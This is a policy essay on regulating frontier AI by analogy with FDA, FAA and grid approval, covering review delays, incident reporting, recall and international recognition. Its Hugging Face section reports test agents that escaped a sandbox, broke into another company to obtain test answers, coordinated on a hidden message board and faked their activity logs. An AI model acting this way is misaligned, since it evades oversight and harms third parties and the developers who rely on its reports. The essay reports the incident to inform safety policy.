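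The developer could pay for the extra computing capacity in proportion to its agents' use. Security costs would be harder to share, because nobody can calculate a model's part in them the way an engineer calculates a power plant's effect on a power line. A model that finds software flaws more easily may force thousands of companies to repair their systems. Conditional access could still help. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners for defensive work, so they had a chance to find and fix flaws before most people could use such a model.

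A clinic platform has clear boundaries, but AI agents in general work across systems that no single organisation controls. PJM can see how much power flows across its region and order plants to change their output within minutes. No equivalent operator can see every developer's agents and order some of them to stop. Cloud companies, payment networks and large websites can each control only part of the system, and an agent may use several of them in one task.

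Even an operator with enough authority would have no validated model of the network of AI agents. Grid engineers have an equipment list and equations for how current flows, but the solar plants and data centres still surprised them. Nobody has comparable equations for how AI agents respond to one another. The network would also change whenever a developer updated a model or a user gave an agent new instructions, so a study could be out of date within days.

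Agents also lack a physical point of connection. A power plant joins the grid at a known substation, where the operator can disconnect it by opening a breaker. An agent can reach a website through an ordinary user account and may look like a person. A website can require registered agents to use a special key and cancel that key if they misbehave, but someone with a model's published weights can run an unregistered agent on their own computer and sign it in as a human customer.

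## The costs of delay and of wrong decisions

Every approval gate holds up good products along with the bad ones. A patient who dies waiting for an effective drug is just as dead as one poisoned by a drug the FDA should have refused, but only the second death is likely to make the news. A regulator has to compare two expected losses:

- loss from approving = *p* × *H*
- loss from refusing = (1 − *p*) × *B*

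Suppose a product has probability *p* of being dangerous, would do harm *H* if it were, and would bring benefit *B* if it were safe. The expected loss is *pH* if the regulator approves it and (1 − *p*)*B* if the regulator rejects it. The regulator should approve if the first loss is smaller.

It can also postpone the decision and run more tests. Suppose a new AI model would be worth $500 million a month more to its users than the model they already have, and there is a 2% chance that it has a dangerous flaw. A two-month review would find half of such flaws and a two-week review a quarter. The longer review has an expected cost of 0.98 × $500 million × 2, or $980 million, and reduces the expected harm by 0.02 × 0.5 × *H*. The best choice depends on the size of the harm:

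| Harm from the flaw | Net gain from two-week review | Net gain from two-month review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | −$195 million | −$880 million | Release at once |
| $100 billion | $255 million | $20 million | Two weeks |
| $1 trillion | $4.8 billion | $9.0 billion | Two months |

The result depends just as much on the probability of a flaw. If that probability were 0.2%, the two-month review would barely break even against a trillion-dollar harm. Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe to within a factor of ten, so people can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about whether to require a review.

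### An error rate for each disease

For drugs, researchers have enough data to attempt the calculation. The FDA usually limits false positives to 2.5%, whatever the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated which limit would do patients the least harm. They counted the side effects of useless drugs, the suffering of patients who miss out on effective ones, and the volunteers who get an ineffective treatment during the trial.

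The best limit was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly. It was 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. It was 1.2% for prostate cancer, so the FDA's standard was too lenient for that disease. In a later version of the analysis, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) put the figure for pancreatic cancer between 23.9% and 27.8%.

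A limit of 27.9% would let many useless drugs through. If half of the drugs in Phase 3 worked and each trial had 90% power, about 24% of the drugs that passed would be useless. If only one in ten worked, the useless share would be about 74%. A dying patient might reasonably accept those odds, but the calculation covers only health, not what patients and insurers would spend on drugs that do nothing.

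An AI regulator could borrow the idea of matching the standard of proof to the stakes. It could accept a fair chance of wrongly approving a model that gives bad tax advice, but only a far smaller chance of wrongly approving one that might help someone start a pandemic.

### Current waiting times

| Gate | Target for the official review | Typical length of the whole process |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs | 10–15 years from discovery |
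| New airliner design | None comparable, because certification runs alongside development | 5–9 years |
| Power plant | 150 days for the cluster study | Median of 60 months in the queue |
| National bank | 120 days from a complete application | Up to 18 months more to open |

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against prior approval, quotes a National Academies figure of 10–15 years for developing a drug. The FDA's official review takes up less than a tenth of that time. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the official review period starts 60 days after the company applies. The review's share of the total understates the regulator's effect, because companies spend much of the remaining time on trials that the FDA requires. Amodei puts the usual time in the regulatory pipeline at seven to eight years.

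The FAA has said that certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine years and certifying a change to an existing one takes three to five. Airbus launched the A321XLR, a long-range version of an older aircraft, in June 2019 and got its European certificate in July 2024. Boeing launched the 777X in 2013 and in October 2025 postponed the first delivery to 2027. Regulators didn't cause all of that delay, since the 777X also had engine and structural problems.

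The median wait for a grid connection tripled from 20 months in 2005 to 60 in 2025, according to the trade group Advanced Energy United (2026). Only 19% of applications lead to a working plant, according to Berkeley Lab figures published by the data site Voronoi. Many of the others were speculative, and developers often withdraw when they learn what the upgrades will cost. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) counted 733 gigawatts of withdrawals in 2025. Waiting times fell in the first half of 2026, but the queue still held 1,919 gigawatts in June, more than all existing American power plants can produce. Applicants who never intend to build can slow down those who do, and an AI regulator with low application fees and a small staff could have the same problem.

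New banks can get preliminary approval fairly quickly. Erebor Bank, founded by technology investors, applied for a national charter in June 2025 and received preliminary approval that October. Founders must raise their capital within 12 months of that approval and open within 18.

### The 1962 drug law

At the end of the 1950s the FDA took about seven months to review a drug, and companies introduced more than 50 new ones a year. After Congress required proof of effectiveness in 1962, that number fell by more than half. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) compared the value of the effective drugs that patients lost with the money they no longer wasted on ineffective ones. He found that the losses were much larger than the savings and that the law had the same net effect as a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

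McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a critique in the same journal. Peltzman couldn't observe what American companies would have invented without the law, and they may have already found many of the easier drugs. The output of new drugs per research dollar also fell in Britain in the 1960s, though less sharply, which suggests that the law explains only part of the American decline. Peltzman's study is also weak evidence about rules meant to prevent rare disasters, because its main comparison was with wasted spending.

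Opponents of prior approval often cite beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says the FDA approved propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. The essay cites estimates of thousands of deaths a year from such delays. The first delay is the stronger part of this example, because after it ended, American doctors could prescribe propranolol off-label for high blood pressure, although many may not have known to do so.

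The COVID-19 vaccines show that much of the usual delay is avoidable. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use in December 2020, three weeks after the company applied. *Peltzman Revisited* concludes that fast approval had "unprecedented net benefits". Pfizer still ran a randomised trial with about 44,000 people. It saved time by running stages in parallel and manufacturing doses before it knew whether the vaccine worked. This was possible largely because governments had promised to buy the doses.

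### Fees and deadlines

By 1991 the FDA took an average of 33 months to review a new drug. The next year Congress let it charge companies fees, and in return the agency promised to meet deadlines. The average fell to 19 months by 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Fees covered about half the cost of drug reviews by 2008, and in fiscal 2026 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million.

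The deadlines may have had a price. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA had approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. They counted withdrawals and "black box" warnings, the strongest kind of warning on a label. The FDA challenged their data. Carpenter admitted that they had left out four or five of the warnings, but said the FDA had missed a number of them too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both versions:

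| | Approved near a deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Original result | 14% had problems | 3% |
| Corrected result | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The correction narrowed the gap but didn't remove it. The corrected figures amount to roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so misclassifying a few drugs could affect the comparison. Reviewers may also take longer over drugs that are riskier to begin with, and finish them just before the deadline. Carpenter's result is therefore consistent with rushed reviews but doesn't prove that rushing caused the problems.

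An AI law with a deadline would also have to specify what happens when officials miss it. If the developer may then release the model, as under the 1938 drug law and OpenAI's 2026 proposal, models will be released untested when the agency has too few testers. If the developer must keep waiting, the deadline does little to protect the developer from delay.

Reviews can also take longer than their fixed periods. The FDA aims to decide most 510(k) device applications in 90 days, but the average in early 2026 was 156 days, partly because the clock stops while the agency waits for a manufacturer to answer questions.

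### Ten months in the life of a model

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, estimates that the length of software tasks AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Length is measured by how long a task would take a skilled person, and a model counts as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. At that rate, the best models would be able to handle tasks about seven times as long at the end of a ten-month review as at the start (2^(10/3.6) ≈ 6.9), compared with about 1.2 times as long for a 30-day review.

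The growth rate seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, though the task lengths themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3. It is less clear how well the trend describes real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from the trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

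A regulator's workload depends on how often developers release models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, as Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). If five developers each released models at that pace and each review took ten months, 20 models would be under review at any time.

A drug that arrives ten months late can still help patients for decades, but AI models are also in use for much less time. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it 16 months later. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, 21 months after its release. A ten-month wait would use up about half of that time, and the developer would have finished several better models before the public got this one.

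### The case against prior approval

Opponents argue that mistakes like the FDA's would do far more harm in AI, because delaying a model could hold back medicine, cybersecurity and scientific research all at once, whereas delaying a drug harms people with one disease. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* also argues that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe, because it has endless uses and people disagree about what "safe" means.

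They also expect officials to be too cautious. An official who approves a harmful product may face a congressional hearing, but nobody blames one who delays a good product, because the people who die without it never learn that it would have saved them. The essay calls these deaths the "invisible graveyard". In 1988, more than 1,000 people protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand access to experimental AIDS drugs, but most people harmed by delays have no such movement to campaign for them.

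Ross Marchand points out in *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that the FDA approves about as many drugs as it did ten years ago, even though companies are testing many more. The FDA could be too cautious, but companies could also be testing weaker candidates or drugs for diseases that are harder to treat.

A third worry is competition. Large companies can afford lawyers and a few months of delay, but a start-up with one product may run out of money. Foreign developers could also catch up while American developers wait for approval. Instead of approval, the essay recommends voluntary testing, shared standards, early access for cybersecurity defenders and a fast response to specific threats.

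The fear that regulators will be too cautious is well founded, and some supporters of AI regulation share it. Amodei, for example, wants the FDA to speed up so that it doesn't delay drugs discovered with AI.

The estimate of lost benefits is less convincing, because people can keep using the previous model during the review and lose only the difference between it and the new one, whereas a patient with an untreatable disease has no existing treatment to use while a drug is reviewed. The difference could still be large if, for example, the new model could find a flaw in hospital software before criminals did. That is a good reason to give defenders early access during the review.

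### A short review

Most of the time in drug development is spent discovering the drug and testing it in people, which an AI regulator would not have to copy. The executive order of June 2026 allows up to 30 days for government testing, and the government's request delayed GPT-5.6's general release by only 13 days. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is generally wary of new rules and thinks a catastrophe unlikely, but calls short delays for safety testing "a reasonable compromise".

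In a month, testers can run thousands of automated hacking tasks and have specialists attack the safeguards, but they can't run a study like the laboratory trial with 153 novices. A short review would therefore mostly check for dangers that officials already know how to test for. The review would also take longer if testers found a serious problem, because the developer would have to fix it or dispute the finding. A law that allowed the model's release on day 30 regardless would defeat the purpose of the review.

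The argument that reviews would let China catch up is also weaker if reviews are short. The best Chinese models with published weights are some months behind the American ones, so a one-month review would give up a limited part of the lead, while a process as long as drug approval would give up all of it. Chinese developers also need their own government's approval before offering a chatbot to the public. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's view that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

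### Delay as the aim

Drug regulators treat delay purely as a harm, but some people want to delay AI so that safety research can catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In November, he proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would be a step in that direction, though the developer could still sell the model in the meantime.

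Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
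|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait for each new model | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later (60-day wait) |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the two analyses aren't independent. Lifland also generously assumed that the 60–90 day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Even so, the result falls well short of the year or two that Amodei wants. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would keep using the best model they were already allowed to use, which would be only slightly worse.

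Anthropic has so far adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimated this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The company's other research continues during the six weeks, so it can make up most of the lost time.

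A longer review before public release would slow AI research even less, since it wouldn't restrict internal use. A government that wants to slow research would do better to keep the release review short and require a longer wait before internal use.

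## Monitoring, withdrawal and enforcement

The shorter the review before release, the more problems officials have to find afterwards. Even long reviews miss some, as drug trials miss rare side effects. An approval requirement therefore depends on reports of what goes wrong in use and on the power to withdraw a product. It also achieves little if firms can skip it without anyone noticing.

### Reports from patients and pilots

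American doctors and patients may report a suspected side effect to the FDA, while the drug's manufacturer must report any serious and unexpected one within 15 days. The agency receives around two million reports a year. These reports can't show how common a side effect is, because doctors report only a fraction of cases. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that the median share of side effects left unreported was 94%.

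FDA analysts therefore compare proportions. If 2% of reports about a new drug mention liver failure, compared with 0.5% of reports about other drugs, they have a reason to investigate. The difference doesn't prove that the drug is the cause, because its patients may have had weaker livers to begin with.

This works badly when the side effect is a common illness. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which many of its older users might have had anyway. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, five years after approval, when a randomised trial clearly showed the risk. About 20 million Americans had taken it by then.

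The FDA can require more studies after approval, but companies often finish them late. *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks* (Moore and Furberg, 2014) found that, for drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 study commitments five years later. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* reports on a newer analysis of 370 drugs approved from 2016 to 2023, which found that companies had completed the studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had any. But only 59 of the 370 drugs had any, compared with more than half of new drugs approved from 2009 to 2012, so the newer analysis probably counted a narrower set of studies.

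Late studies can delay safety measures. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's watchdog, found that about half of the required studies completed in fiscal 2014 led to label changes or other safety measures.

In aviation, airlines must report accidents and many equipment failures, and manufacturers must report certain defects within 24 hours of confirming them. The United States also has a confidential system for reporting near misses. In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 descended too early while approaching Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United warned its pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. Since 1976 pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report such mistakes to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA normally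 won't penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

### Withdrawal, grounding and disconnection

Manufacturers usually withdraw a dangerous drug themselves. If one refuses, the FDA normally has to offer it a hearing before withdrawing approval. In October 2020 the agency proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, after its confirmatory trial failed. Makena stayed on the market until April 2023.

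The FAA can act much faster. When it finds a dangerous fault that other aircraft of the same design probably share, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order that identifies the aircraft, the inspection or repair they need, and the deadline. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft, and the first of them carried passengers again about three weeks later.

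Software can also make the repair quicker. In November 2025 Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer on its A320 family. About 6,000 aircraft needed a fix, most by returning to an earlier version of the software. Airlines knew where every aircraft was and who was responsible for it, so they were able to fix nearly all of them by the end of the weekend.

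Grid operators can disconnect a power plant within seconds, because their spare generation can replace it.

### Recalling a model

A developer can withdraw a model within hours if it runs on the developer's own servers, without first finding its users. OpenAI reported in November that a central system can stop the output of one of its own jobs within 35 seconds of a halt order.

Suddenly withdrawing a model can also do harm if people depend on it, for example to book urgent medical appointments. The developer could keep an older approved model ready to take over, just as grid operators keep spare generating capacity, though this wouldn't help if both models had the same fault.

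A developer cannot recall a model's weights once they are public. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of LLaMA, a language model, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but copies kept circulating. Stolen weights could spread the same way. Defenders would then have to make the model less useful to criminals, for example by repairing software flaws or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

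The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the average lag at about three months. This short lag limits what a withdrawal can achieve. If a regulator withdraws a hosted model that is dangerously good at hacking, and an open-weight model matches it four months later, defenders have gained four months. That may be enough time for defenders to repair the most important systems if they start at once.

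### The attack on Hugging Face

A 35-second halt helps only once somebody knows that something is wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. It had turned off the safety classifiers and put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents exploited an unknown software flaw to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, to get the answers to the test.

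KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing. According to Mission Local, OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, later investigated with OpenAI's permission. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a hidden message board that agents were using, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But OpenAI let them examine only 18 days of activity, and the investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or response.

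California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but on 10 August a state emergency official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold". California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of such incidents, which has four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

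In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The faked logs, which became public in late August, make deception much more plausible. The risk of catastrophe is harder to establish, because the attack did little damage. Arnold and Llerena object that developers often can't judge deception or catastrophic risk without an investigation, which a report should trigger.

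Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, and none of them triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Outsiders can't easily tell what else developers have reported, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying". The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the state to publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027.

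### Deadlines and penalties

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |

New York's reporting deadline runs from when the developer reasonably believes that an incident has happened, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The shorter deadline does not cover incidents outside the definition, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

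A Californian report also contains little: the developer gives the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Separately, large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The deadlines in the table come from a voluntary code that developers can follow to show compliance. The code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits the Hugging Face attack better than California's definition does. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's template for these reports makes clear that reporting an incident is not an admission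 of wrongdoing.

Penalties in the United States are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $3 million for repeat violations. California's strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue, so a developer might prefer the fine to an embarrassing report.

After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In November the state recommended wider incident reporting and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments. The recommendations are not yet law, and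 a shutdown order would do little about weights that people had already downloaded.

### Borrowing from medicine and aviation

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor or control AI models in use, such as checking customers' identities, filtering answers and cutting off access. Companies already use the basic technology for 15 of them. Google's cloud service, for example, keeps prompts and answers for 60 days for some models, including Fable and Mythos. But none of the 20 would be adequate against a government that wanted to evade them, and someone who fine-tunes a model can remove many of its built-in controls.

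Ansari borrows from drug monitoring the idea of studying a product as people use it, with reports going to the regulator instead of the developer. The system would have to pick out a few severe problems from many minor ones. Ansari also borrows aviation's rules that incident reports stay separate from decisions about liability and that investigators be independent of both the operator and the regulator.

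The Hugging Face investigation is a good argument for independent investigators. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, is independent of the FAA and can subpoena records, so an airline can't restrict it to 18 days of evidence.

NASA's confidential reporting system would be harder to copy for AI. An airline pilot can stay anonymous among tens of thousands of others, but there are only about five frontier developers, so a detailed report would often identify the company and perhaps the employee. After the dismissals at OpenAI, staff have reason to worry about being identified.

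Doctors also usually know which drugs a patient has taken, but the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public didn't learn whose agent it was until OpenAI disclosed it. Records of every query would help investigators, but they would also contain people's medical and legal questions. Ansari considers keeping such records legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting.

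### Finding an unapproved model

Companies find it hard to sell an unapproved drug openly, because hospitals and insurers would notice. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the exceptions are marginal, such as dietary supplements and home-grown cannabis. An unapproved airliner would also be hard to operate unnoticed, because it would need an airport, insurance and a registration number. Aircraft parts are easier to fake. In 2023 staff at the Portuguese airline TAP questioned the paperwork for an engine part, which helped expose AOG Technics, a British company that had sold thousands of parts with forged documents. A large power plant would show up on the grid operator's meters, though homeowners sometimes connect solar panels without telling the utility.

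AI training has a similar divide between large and small. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 can manage in practice:

| Training run | Operations | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier model | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 100 days |
| Fine-tuning an existing model | 10²² | 8 | 36 days |

The first run would need about 40 megawatts, as much as roughly 30,000 American homes, while the second would fit on one server in an office. Chip sales, power contracts and satellite images could all reveal a data centre large enough for the first run. They wouldn't reveal what the chips were doing, because a company could use the same ones to answer customers' questions. To find out, an inspector would need the operator's records or a reliable way to check the chips themselves.

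*Certified Safe* recommends more research on tracking computing power. Employees may be a better source of information, since they can know what a training run is for. But late amendments to California's AI law narrowed its protections for whistleblowers, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law now mainly protects safety staff, so an engineer who maintains the servers and notices a secret training run may have less protection.

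Auditors might also notice that a model was missing from a company's list if they compared the list with the company's computing bills. Illinois is the only state that requires independent audits of AI developers' safety practices, according to Dunne (2026).

### Recognition between countries

Aircraft makers sell worldwide, so authorities try not to repeat one another's work. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the FAA certifies American designs and EASA validates them, focusing on new features and points where European rules differ. The roles are reversed for European designs.

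The 737 MAX crashes strained this trust. Regulators had usually followed the authority that certified the aircraft, but China grounded the MAX two days before the FAA did, and the EU one day before. EASA then did its own review and flight tests, and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. EASA still validates American designs, but it now examines more of the critical systems itself.

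Recognition can also be slow when regulators trust each other less. China certified its C919 airliner in 2022, but in April 2025 the head of EASA said European approval would take another three to six years.

For frontier models, the United States and the EU issue no approval that another government could recognise. China does approve chatbots, but mostly on the basis of what they say. A more realistic start would be for governments to accept one another's test results. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, which could help governments compare what developers promise. But a government that relied on foreign tests would also need to know:

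- what the tests measured and what counted as a pass
- whether the model on sale was the one the testers had examined
- whether the testers could have published a bad result

Ansari suggests that countries could set up a shared authority to verify digitally signed evidence of which model is running and how it performed. That would help with the second question but not much with the third.

The United States and the EU could probably manage some of this. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU's AI Act already allows confidential information-sharing with other countries under suitable agreements. California has a simple form of one-way recognition, in which a developer can meet its reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has decided is at least as strict.

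Mutual recognition would be much harder with China. The NSA is unlikely to share a classified hacking benchmark with Chinese officials, who would have little reason to trust a result they couldn't check. The two countries could start by warning each other about stolen model weights or escaped AI agents. Aviation offers a precedent for cooperation without full recognition. After a Boeing 737 crashed in China in 2022, American investigators helped the Chinese authorities examine its flight recorders.

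A country's drug approval process can protect its people even if other countries have none. The FDA kept thalidomide off the American market while it was sold in other countries. This protected Americans because the drug harmed only the families of those who took it. If the EU refused to approve an AI model, law-abiding Europeans would lose access to it, but a criminal abroad could still use it to attack a European hospital.

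An American requirement would reach further, because most frontier developers are in the United States. It could cover training and internal use as well as sales, so it could delay a dangerous model everywhere. Developers might move some work abroad to avoid it, and it wouldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights.
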